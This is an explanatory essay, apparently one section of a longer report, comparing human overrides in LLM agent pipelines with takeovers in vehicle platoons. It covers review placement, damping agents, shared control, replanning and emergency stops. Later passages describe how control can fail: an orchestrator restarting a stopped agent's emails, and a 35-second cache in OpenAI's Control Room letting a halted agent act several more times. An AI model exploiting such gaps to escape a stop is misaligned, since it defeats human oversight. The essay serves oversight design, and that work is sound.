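In two applications, REVISE needed 41% and 56% fewer model calls than a full restart. The savings depend on how the steps are connected and on how detailed the records are. In a straight pipeline like the newsletter's, every step after the edit has to run again. If the records don't show what a step read, the program reruns more steps, and without any detailed records it restarts everything.

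Qi and colleagues also looked for late messages in 5,825 real coding sessions. In 118 of them (2%), the agent was visibly still working while a new message from the user waited. Half of the overlapping responses finished within about six seconds of the message, but the longest took more than 14 minutes. Of the 30 messages the team examined, 20 were real changes to the task. Late corrections thus seem uncommon when a person works with one agent. They may be more common in pipelines that run for hours before anyone looks.

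A late correction is easier if the final output hasn't gone out, as a demonstration in *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) shows. A scientific workflow started from a table in which two labels had been deliberately swapped. All seven steps, including the source table, passed their checks, yet the final report recommended the wrong setting. When a correction to the table arrived, the system marked the table and all six results built on it as invalid and chose to recompute them. Nobody had released the report yet, so there was nothing to compensate for.

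## Where in a chain should people intervene?

People should usually check an output before any other agent uses it, and check most carefully the outputs that many agents depend on. They should also check just before any irreversible action. Overriding an agent after others have used its output is more disruptive, because they all have to react. A person who reviews only the end of the chain has to find errors after they have spread.

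### Early overrides and early errors

Suppose six agents work in a line, and someone overrides agent k, causing a disturbance of size 1 there. If the gain at every handoff is g, the disturbances at its dependent agents add up to

g + g² + … + g⁶⁻ᵏ

The table gives this sum for two gains, chosen only for illustration.

| Overridden agent | Total disturbance at gain 1.2 | Total disturbance at gain 0.6 |
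|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The choice of which agent to override matters most in chains that amplify disturbances. At a gain of 1.2, overriding agent 1 causes more than seven times as much disturbance as overriding agent 5. At a gain of 0.6, it causes only about 2.3 times as much, and the total disturbance stays below 1.5 however long the chain is.

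Stepping in only near the end, as this table alone would suggest, lets early agents' errors pass through the same handoffs as overrides. If an error spreads with the same gain, an uncorrected mistake by agent 1 also adds up to 8.9. The mistake may also become harder to spot along the way, as Singh and Pawar's test suggested.

A late override can also leave part of the error in place, such as when someone corrects a commentary but not the wrong ranking behind it. Late overrides work well for changes that nothing else depends on, such as rewording a clumsy headline.

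### Before or after the handoff

A person can choose both which agent to override and when to do it. The total of 8.9 assumes that the other five agents have already used agent 1's output. If agent 2 hasn't started, the same override delays the chain but causes no rework.

In the newsletter example, the second agent finishes its table at 9:00. The third agent works until 9:10 and the fourth until 9:30, when the fifth sends the newsletter. Suppose a rerun takes as long as the original work.

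| When the editor corrects the table | Discarded work | Newsletter goes out |
|---|---|---|
| 9:05, while the third agent waits | None | 9:35 |
| 9:15 | 15 minutes | 9:45 |
| 9:29 | 29 minutes | 9:59 |

The editor makes the same change to the same table each time, so only the timing differs. By 9:15, the fourth agent has also emailed the company's press office.

However, a check before the handoff takes five minutes for every issue, including those with no errors. It is worth its cost if

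c < p·d·L

where c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the reviewer finds it, and L is the loss that finding it avoids. Suppose one table in five contains an error and the editor finds 80% of them. A five-minute check then pays off only if each error it catches would otherwise cost more than 31 minutes. Avoiding a 15-minute delay isn't enough to justify it, but avoiding a correction to several thousand readers probably is.

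In a chain that amplifies errors, L is largest for the early agents. If the loss is proportional to the total disturbance and the gain is 1.2, catching an error at agent 1 is about seven times as valuable as catching one at agent 5. Later agents amplify any change to agent 1's output, which makes a late correction to it very disruptive and an early check valuable. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office and technical work, also includes checking intermediate results before dependent steps as an example of an improved workflow.

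Cars don't have this option, because a driver who sees standing water has to brake wherever she is in the line.

### When an early check is not enough

Some errors show only in the final result. Every paragraph of a newsletter might be accurate while the opening recommends a company that the last page warns against. Someone has to read the whole newsletter to notice the contradiction, and then work out which agent to correct.

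That second step can be difficult. *JudgeFlow* (2026) notes that most methods for improving agent workflows rely on a score for the whole run, which doesn't identify the step that failed. It adds a judge that identifies the step most likely to have caused each failure. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, argue that repairs are often poorly targeted unless someone first finds the root cause. Their program uses records of past runs to derive rules for how each step should behave, then looks for the step that broke them. Both systems repair a workflow for future runs, but an editor who wants to correct the current issue also has to find the step that failed. It may be best to look for an error at the end of the chain and then correct it near the start.

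Irreversible actions need their own check, however late in the chain they come. An early check can't catch a mistake that the fifth agent makes when it chooses the mailing list. Irreversible actions can also come in the middle of a chain, so a single check before the newsletter goes out would come too late to stop the fourth agent's email to the press office.

In a branching workflow, an agent's position is a poor guide to how much depends on it. Suppose the second agent sends its table to three agents, each with a gain of 0.6. Each branch damps the disturbance, but the three disturbances add up to 1.8 times the original, which is more than the total for a single line of any length with the same gain. People should therefore count the agents that depend on an output, directly or indirectly, and check the output before it branches.

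Checking can take more time than it saves. If only one table in fifty contained an error, each error the editor caught would have to save more than five hours to justify spending five minutes on each table. It would be better for him to check a sample of tables or use an ordinary program to compare the figures with the accounts.

### How much can reviewers check?

The calculation above assumes that the editor finds 80% of errors, but people who oversee agents may find far fewer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, using an agent that operates a web browser. The agent lists its steps, summarises them, lets people take over the browser, and must ask for approval before any action it can't reverse.

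In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. The person and the agent together got 1 of 9 attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 when collecting recipes, and 10 of 12 when working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

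The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the team built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that a better display can speed up a review without making it more reliable.

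None of these studies compared reviews at different points in a chain, but they give some reason to check a small output with a definite right answer, such as a revenue table, instead of relying on a summary of the whole run. A detailed list of steps overwhelmed participants, and a summary could hide the mistake.

Early checks have a different weakness, which is that the reviewer can't yet see what an output will lead to. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a flight with a one-hour layover. The traveller approves it because it is cheap, without knowing that it carries a 30% risk of delay or that a later flight would avoid this for $50 more. The paper proposes that agents show simulated outcomes before asking for approval. The newsletter's editor might notice a wrong revenue figure more easily if he saw that it would drop a company from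 fourth place to seventh. The paper doesn't test the idea with users, and it warns that language models may invent consequences or leave out important ones.

Adding more checks also has drawbacks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also argue that people need to follow the work as it happens, because reviewing outputs alone misses some errors. But agents produce intermediate material faster than anyone can read it, and supervising automation for long periods weakens the skills and awareness people need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and did not run an experiment.

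The editor therefore has to focus on the checks that are most useful. Suppose the editor can either check every output hurriedly, with a 30% chance of noticing an error each time, or check only the revenue table carefully, with an 80% chance. With hurried checks, the editor would have four chances to catch an error that starts in the table: in the table itself, the ranking, the commentary and the layout. The chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, slightly lower than with the single careful check.

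That is nearly as good as the careful check, but the hurried checks catch only 30% of errors before another agent uses the table. The 76% is also optimistic, because it holds only if someone who has overlooked an error once is just as likely to notice it the next time. But a single careful check of the table can't catch mistakes that later agents make. The editor might do best to check the table carefully, skip the ranking if an ordinary program computes it, and save the rest of his attention for the version about to go out. If he oversees several pipelines, he has even less time for each, as Waymo's remote workers did during the San Francisco power cut.

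### One car among twenty drivers

Designers can also add agents that damp disturbances without human review. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui et al., 2017) showed that a single autonomous car can do this for about twenty human drivers. In experiments in Arizona, 21 or 22 cars drove round a 260-metre circular track. The team asked the drivers to drive as they would in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Stop-and-go waves formed within one to three minutes, although nothing blocked the road.

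One car then began to drive at close to the average speed of the traffic, slowing down only when it got too near the car ahead. When the car ahead sped up, a gap opened between them. When the car ahead braked, the gap let the car following it brake much less, so the cars behind had less reason to slow down.

The table compares the first period with waves to the best period with the controlled car. Spread is the standard deviation of the cars' speeds.

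| What controlled the car's speed | Spread | Fuel use | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, with a target speed from an observer | −81% | −43% | +14% |
| Trained driver, with a target speed from an observer | −50% | −22% | +10% |
| Program that estimated the target speed itself | −55% | −28% | −3% |

The figures probably overstate the method's effect somewhat, because each comes from one run and uses the best period. But the waves also came and went as the team changed the settings. With the first program, the spread was smallest at a target of 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s, the car's target was faster than the traffic, so it had to keep braking, and the wave returned. The wave shrank again when the team lowered the target, and it came back after they switched the program off.

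The trained driver's result shows that a person can control an agent without disturbing the chain. He held a steady speed and halved the spread. Unlike a driver who takes over because of standing water, though, he had practised beforehand and someone else had worked out the target for him.

A circular track makes damping easier because every wave keeps coming back to the controlled car. Suppose each of 20 human drivers enlarges a wave by 5%. The wave then grows by a factor of 2.65 each lap, so the controlled car has to pass on less than 38% of it to shrink it overall. With 40 drivers, the car would have to pass on less than 14%. Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues (2021) analyse such a ring mathematically in *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle* and conclude that stronger damping requires more automated cars for the same number of human drivers.

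### How far does the calming effect reach?

On an open road, a damping car helps the traffic behind it, but only for a limited distance. The CIRCLES project, which ran the 100-car test, measured this on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of the cars, a Toyota RAV4 that drove through a stop-and-go wave in the morning rush hour on 16 November 2022. Roadside cameras tracked the vehicles around it.

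The variance of speeds was 52% lower among cars up to 400 metres behind the RAV4 than among cars up to 1,400 metres in front. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation was about 31% lower, compared with 81% in the best result on the track. The table shows how the effect changes when the comparison includes cars further behind.

| Cars included behind the RAV4 | Change in speed variance |
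|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

Speeds began to swing again about 600 metres behind the controlled car. If cars in slow traffic are 20 metres apart, 600 metres holds about 30 of them, so keeping one lane smooth would take roughly one controlled car in 30. This result comes from one car and one wave, and the traffic in front may have differed from the traffic behind for other reasons. But the wave did not die out in another lane, which had no controlled car.

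The RAV4's controller sometimes disengaged, such as when another car cut in closely. The driver then took over and restored a suitable gap before switching the controller back on. If traffic was too slow to switch it back on, he followed its commands by hand, so a takeover didn't have to end the damping.

A damping car can itself disturb traffic if its estimate of the traffic is wrong. Hayat and colleagues found that when the RAV4's sensors stopped detecting the car ahead, the controller could underestimate the traffic's speed. The RAV4 would then drive too slowly and fall too far back for its radar to detect that car again. To prevent this, the controller gradually speeds the RAV4 up until the radar regains the signal.

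The project also gave its cars information from further ahead. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a central planner that sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network, while each car's own controller kept that car safe. Commercial traffic data was about three minutes old when it arrived, so the planner combined it with a forecast and with reports the cars sent every second.

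*Numerical Investigation of Traffic State Reconstruction and Control Using Connected Automated Vehicles* (2020) suggests that vehicles' own measurements can make up for much of the information a controller lacks. In its simulations, the average distance between controlled vehicles influenced the results most. When that distance was 500 metres, a controller with full information about the traffic removed nearly 80% of the delay, and one that relied on the vehicles' measurements removed about 72%. In one case, four vehicles reached a jam before the damping vehicle but sent no data. The controller underestimated the size of the jam, and the damping vehicle dissolved only part of it.

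### Where to put a damping agent

The best place for a damping agent depends on where disturbances start. The table shows the total disturbance at all dependent agents when one agent in the earlier six-agent chain has a gain of 0.4 instead of 1.2. The average covers overrides at each of the first five agents.

| Damping agent | Override at agent 1 | Override at agent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
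| None | 8.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Agent 2 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Agent 4 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Agent 6 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

If every override happens at agent 1, agent 2 should do the damping, but if overrides are equally likely at each agent, an agent in the middle of the chain is a better choice. Measuring only the last agent can't distinguish between the three designs, because in each of them a disturbance from agent 1 has shrunk to 0.83 by agent 6.

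When a chain has several agents that damp disturbances, spreading them out is often better. *Optimal Formation of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic Flow* (Li, Wang and Zheng, 2020) calculates how to arrange automated cars among human drivers to best reduce disturbances throughout the traffic. The best arrangement is usually either even spacing or a platoon, depending on the traffic. A platoon can be the worst choice if the human drivers strongly amplify disturbances.

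*Cooperative Formation of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) compares the two arrangements for two or four automated cars among 8 to 40 vehicles, using typical settings for human drivers. Even spacing was best and a platoon was worst, and the difference grew quickly with the number of vehicles. This fits the motorway results, since a platoon leaves a long line of human drivers in which a disturbance can grow. *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025) finds a stronger effect in simulations with a higher share of automated vehicles, so adding more damping cars also helps.

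In a pipeline, an ordinary program could damp changes by comparing an agent's old and new outputs and holding back changes that don't follow from the correction. The results from traffic suggest putting such programs between the agents that amplify changes most, instead of all at the end. Nobody seems to have tested this for human overrides. A program that holds back too much would block corrections, just as a damping car with too low a target speed would hold up traffic.

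### Steering along the way or choosing afterwards

Adding an agent that intervenes can also backfire. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital with a system called Pythia. One agent looks for a symptom in doctors' notes, other agents study its mistakes and rewrite its instructions, and the cycle repeats. The team ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms, using 200 notes to improve the instructions and another 200 to test them.

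The system tended to overcorrect. After false alarms, the agents tightened the instructions so much that the system missed real cases, then loosened them too far, and the swings grew. The problem was worst for brain fog, a symptom of long COVID that appeared in only 3% of the notes. In the third and sixth rounds, the system found none of the cases in the test notes but was still 95% to 97% accurate, because nearly all the notes were negative.

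The team tried two remedies. A guiding agent checked the results after each round and told the system to change direction if they hadn't improved. A selector agent waited until all seven rounds were finished, then chose the version that had done best on the first 200 notes. The table gives F1 scores on the test notes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system finds most real cases and raises few false alarms.

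| Symptom | Seventh version | Best result with guiding agent | Version chosen by selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The paper summarized in Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that the guiding agent reduced the swings on the first 200 notes but fitted the instructions too closely to those notes. For brain fog, the score was 0.47 on them and zero on the test notes. For shortness of breath, the guiding agent did as well as the selector. The summary, by the same research group, instead says the guiding agent made the swings worse.

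The selector's success is also less impressive than it looks, because it chose the first version for all three symptoms, and stopping after one round would have given the same results. For brain fog, the second version would have scored 0.44 on the test notes, but the selector had no good way to detect this. At 3% prevalence, each set of 200 notes contains only about six real cases, so one or two of them can determine which version looks best.

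A person who changes a system's direction after every result could make the same mistake as the guiding agent, especially if each result is based on a few cases. But both agents that intervened in this study were AI systems, and Pythia works in a loop, so the study doesn't show how human overrides affect a one-way chain.

A person can choose between finished versions without disturbing other agents only if the system keeps every version and acts on none of them before the choice. The newsletter's editor could ask the fourth agent for three commentaries and pick one before 9:30. But if the revenue table were wrong, all three commentaries would probably contain the same mistake.

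## How can an override be carried out with less disruption to dependent agents?

An override disrupts dependent agents less if they receive early notice, have enough slack to adjust and can plan their responses together. A person can also take control gradually, but the automation then keeps partial control for a while. In an emergency, these steps should not delay the override, so the chain needs enough slack to absorb one that comes without warning.

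### Sharing control during a takeover

Cars in a CACC platoon may be only half a second apart, and a driver who suddenly has control at that distance tends to brake hard. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, cite research that drivers need 7 to 9 seconds to regain their driving ability. They propose a controller that shares control with the driver in the meantime by blending two commands:

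acceleration = αₕ·(driver's command) + αₘ·(machine's command)

Here αₕ is the human's share of control and αₘ is the machine's, and they add up to 1. If the driver has 30% of the control and brakes at 5 m/s² when the machine would brake at 1 m/s², the car brakes at 2.2 m/s².

The machine also predicts how the driver will respond to its commands. In its model, the driver wants a larger gap and doesn't mind going slower than the car ahead, while the machine's objective is to match that car's speed. The machine uses the model to calculate her best response to each possible command, and chooses its command accordingly. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first, knowing how the other will react. The machine receives the planned actions of the car ahead by radio, whereas the driver sees only what that car is doing now.

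The tests were computer simulations in which each automated car in the platoon shared control with its own modelled driver. When the car in front of the platoon sped up and slowed down regularly, swings in the gaps shrank from car to car if the driver's share of control was 20% but grew if it was above 40%. The string stability limit was the 32.7% mentioned earlier. When the car in front braked hard, the platoon kept safe gaps if the driver's share was below 40%, but cars collided when drivers had most of the control.

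Wang and colleagues report that their controller reduces the effect on following traffic by up to 60%. This figure matches the drop from 100 seconds of disturbed traffic when drivers have full control to 40 seconds when the machine does, so the largest reduction comes from drivers not taking over at all.

A person limited to a third of the control has not fully taken over, but the guarantee of string stability no longer applies once her share passes 32.7%. If her share rises steadily from zero to 100% over ten seconds, it passes that limit after 3.3 seconds. In the team's simulation, a gradual handover removed the hard braking at the start. But the car in front was driving at a constant 36 km/h, so the test doesn't show what happens if a disturbance arrives halfway through.

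Sharing control mainly allows time for the driver to get ready and the gap to grow. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the driver's share of control below 30% until the gap is large enough.

### Making room first

At 100 km/h, a half-second gap is 14 metres and a 1.5-second gap is 42 metres, so a driver who switches from the shorter gap to the longer one needs another 28 metres. Her car can add that distance in 5 seconds by driving 20 km/h slower than the car ahead, or in 20 seconds by driving 5 km/h slower. Every car behind has to fall back by the same 28 metres, but the gentler slowdown gives them more time to do it.

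How much this helps cars further back depends on which swings in speed the line amplifies. In the earlier example of ACC cars with a 1.5-second time gap, the swing amplified most took about 21 seconds. The 20-second slowdown contains only about 5% as much of that swing as the 5-second one. Driving 10 km/h slower for 10 seconds is much less effective, because that slowdown still contains 73% as much. The cars also amplify slower swings, and even the 20-second slowdown contains 43% as much of a 30-second swing as the 5-second one. Spreading the braking over a few extra seconds may therefore make the takeover more comfortable for the driver but do little for the twentieth car behind her.

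The cars behind can make room too. If car four widens its gap before the driver of car three brakes, it can slow down more gently. To widen the gap in time, it needs a signal that she is about to take over.

### Telling dependent agents

With sensors alone, car four loses 5.6 metres of its gap if it reacts a second late to the drop from 100 to 80 km/h. A radio message that arrives a tenth of a second after the driver touches the brake would cut the loss to about 0.6 metres, if car four acts on it immediately.

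The message would also list the information that the cars behind should discard, including the leader's speed and any plan that car three's automation had already broadcast. El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a flag that marks which steps agents should leave out of their learning, whereas this message would change how agents act now.

Announcing a possible takeover can itself cause a disturbance. If cars widen their gaps whenever a driver rests her foot on the brake, they will often slow down for takeovers that never happen. It may be better to respond in proportion to how likely the takeover is, for example by easing off slightly at first.

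### Replanning around the driver

Kennedy, Heinovski and colleagues (2023), in *Centralized Model Predictive Control with Human-Driver Interaction for Platooning*, designed a controller that leaves the driver in full control of her own car and adjusts all the others. One central program commands the whole platoon. Every tenth of a second, it does the following:

1. It checks whether every car carried out its last command. If a driver has taken over, the program marks her car as human-driven.
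2. It predicts what she will do. It assumes that she will keep accelerating or braking as she is now, unless that would break the speed limit, put the car into reverse or exceed what the car can do.
3. It resets the platoon's target, starting from her current position and speed.
4. It plans the other cars' movements for the next 1.5 seconds, within limits on spacing, speed and acceleration. It carries out the first tenth of a second of that plan and then starts again.

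Kennedy and colleagues simulated five cars travelling at 100 km/h, with successive front bumpers 13 to 21 metres apart. The driver of car three braked to a stop, later drove on at 40 km/h and finally handed control back. The other cars began to react within a tenth of a second and stopped without breaking the spacing limit. The researchers note that a simpler controller would have commanded cars four and five to drive through car three.

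Staying within the spacing limit doesn't rule out a collision, because the limit was 2 metres between front bumpers and the simulated cars were 2.5 metres long. However, the controller's target was 5 to 8 metres between stopped cars, which leaves a reasonable margin.

Cars one and two also stopped, although nothing was in their way. Kennedy and colleagues chose this because they wanted the platoon to stay together and an emergency brake by one car to be "obeyed by the platoon". In the motorway example, the same rule would slow two cars that have already passed the standing water. Splitting the platoon behind car two, with car three as the new leader, would avoid this.

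The simulations give only limited evidence of string stability. In the only test, the disturbance started at the first car and had nearly disappeared by the gap between cars four and five. An override in the middle of a longer line might behave differently. The controller also needs prompt and reliable messages from every car, and the team left delayed or unreliable communication to future work.

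A comparison in the same paper shows why string stability alone isn't enough. It used an older controller that is string stable in theory but ignores limits on speed and spacing. Cars four and five collided after 25 seconds, before any driver had intervened.

### The same measures in a pipeline

Blending makes little sense for most of what language-model agents produce. If the old revenue figure is $400 million and the editor's is $460 million, giving the editor 30% of the control produces $418 million, which is wrong. A pipeline can instead pause at a handoff, so the editor's change can take full effect before the next agent starts.

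*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software that can pause for human approval and replan. A layer between the agents intercepts any action that needs approval, pauses the run, shows a person the proposed action with its context, and continues according to the person's decision. An orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents, can reroute work or replace an agent. A separate program with fixed rules checks each of these changes, so the orchestrator can't give itself new permissions.

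An override can also be flagged on the output itself, with a note such as "overridden by the editor at 9:05; replaces $400 million". This could stop the third agent from changing the figure back to match an older source. The software that Luo and Leon-Garcia describe records every action it intercepts, but it sends those records to the orchestrator and an audit log, so dependent agents might not see them. A flag may also not be enough on its own, since agents in Singh and Pawar's tests sometimes dropped a correction they had received.

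Longer deadlines and queues of other work can make an override less disruptive. If the editor expects to hold the revenue table for longer than the next agent will wait, he should extend that agent's deadline first. Meanwhile, the agent could work on pages that don't use the table. Deadlines are easy to overlook. An example configuration in Luo and Leon-Garcia's paper limits a whole run to 180 seconds and also requires human approval before an agent writes a note. If the limit includes time spent waiting for approval, a four-minute review would end the run.

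The table shows how far researchers have tested each measure.

| Measure | In vehicles | In pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual transfer, or a pause at a handoff | Simulated by Wang and colleagues with modelled drivers | Pauses tested by Luo and Leon-Garcia, with automatic approval |
| Announcement | Kennedy and colleagues simulated a marker for the human-driven car, without advance warning | Apparently untested for overrides |
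| Extra room beforehand | Recommended by Wang and colleagues, but not tested separately | Apparently untested for overrides |
| Replanning | Simulated by Kennedy and colleagues with five cars | Tested by Qi and colleagues for late corrections |

Luo and Leon-Garcia ran their prototype 50 times on each of three applications and injected faults into half the runs. A script approved every request, so nobody kept the agents waiting or changed their output. The runs therefore show that the software can pause, but they don't show how dependent agents respond to what a person does during the pause.

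### Does smoothing weaken human control?

One objection to these methods is that people override an agent because they want it to do something else immediately. Blending is the clearest case. Suppose a driver brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that the machine hasn't detected and isn't braking for. If she has 30% of the control, the car brakes at only 1.8 m/s². From 100 km/h, it then needs 214 metres to stop instead of 64. Wang and Zhou's recordings suggest that such blind spots are common in urgent takeovers.

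Kennedy's controller avoids this problem because the driver's command takes full effect in her own car and only the other cars adjust. Announcements and wider gaps behind her don't weaken her command either. Designers can therefore do most of the smoothing in the dependent agents without changing the override.

Blending is easier to justify for a planned takeover, such as leaving the motorway from a tightly spaced platoon. The driver isn't in a hurry and may not be ready, and full human control led to collisions in Wang and colleagues' hard-braking simulation. She should still be able to end the blending at once, such as by pressing the brake hard.

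Replanning can also undo the override. If the newsletter's editor stops the fourth agent because it is emailing press offices, an orchestrator might treat the agent as failed and start a replacement that sends the emails. The fixed rules in Luo and Leon-Garcia's design wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the replacement needs no new permissions. The flag has to distinguish a failed agent from one that a person stopped, and the orchestrator must not reassign the stopped action until a person allows it.

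Waiting for a handoff can also do harm. If the fourth agent is writing a commentary that someone will have to redo, letting it finish wastes only a few minutes of computing, but if it is sending emails, more messages that nobody can recall go out every minute the editor waits.

### Emergency stops

When harm is imminent, stopping the agent takes priority over limiting disruption to its dependents. A driver who sees a child in the road can't spend 20 seconds opening a gap before braking, so the cars behind must already have enough room to stop.

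Suppose car three brakes at 6 m/s² from 100 km/h and car four can brake just as hard. Car four needs a gap of 28 metres if it reacts a second late, or about 3 metres if a radio message lets it react within a tenth of a second. A platoon with half-second gaps of 14 metres can therefore stop safely only if car three announces its braking by radio. If car four can manage only 5 m/s², it needs another 13 metres in either case, so 14 metres is slightly too short even with the message and far too short without it.

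People can prepare a pipeline for an override by holding irreversible actions until someone releases them, giving every agent a rule for missing input, and saving states so that the work can be repaired afterwards. The stop also has to reach the right agents, because if the editor stops only the second agent, the fifth can still send a newsletter based on the wrong table. Stopping all dependent agents at once is disruptive, but it prevents them from spreading the error while people work out what went wrong.

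OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes an emergency stop built into a central system that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. According to Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, the company had reason to review its procedures because an alert had not led to the expected stop.

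The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops jobs. Monitoring models check the trained model's reasoning and actions, and either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which then refuses the job's requests for model output. A cache of earlier permissions can delay the refusal by up to 35 seconds, so an agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions after the decision to stop it. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

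That account covers only the job named in the order, not the jobs that depend on it. Denying a job further model output doesn't withdraw the files or messages it has already produced, so a dependent job could keep using them. To prevent this, staff would have to stop the dependent jobs too, which requires a record of which jobs use which outputs.

If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. This protects human control, since nobody can escape a stop by disabling the system. But one fault can then interrupt every connected job at once, and the jobs may all try to resume together. Dependent jobs need to survive such an interruption, because people will hesitate to use a stop if it regularly ruins days of unrelated work.
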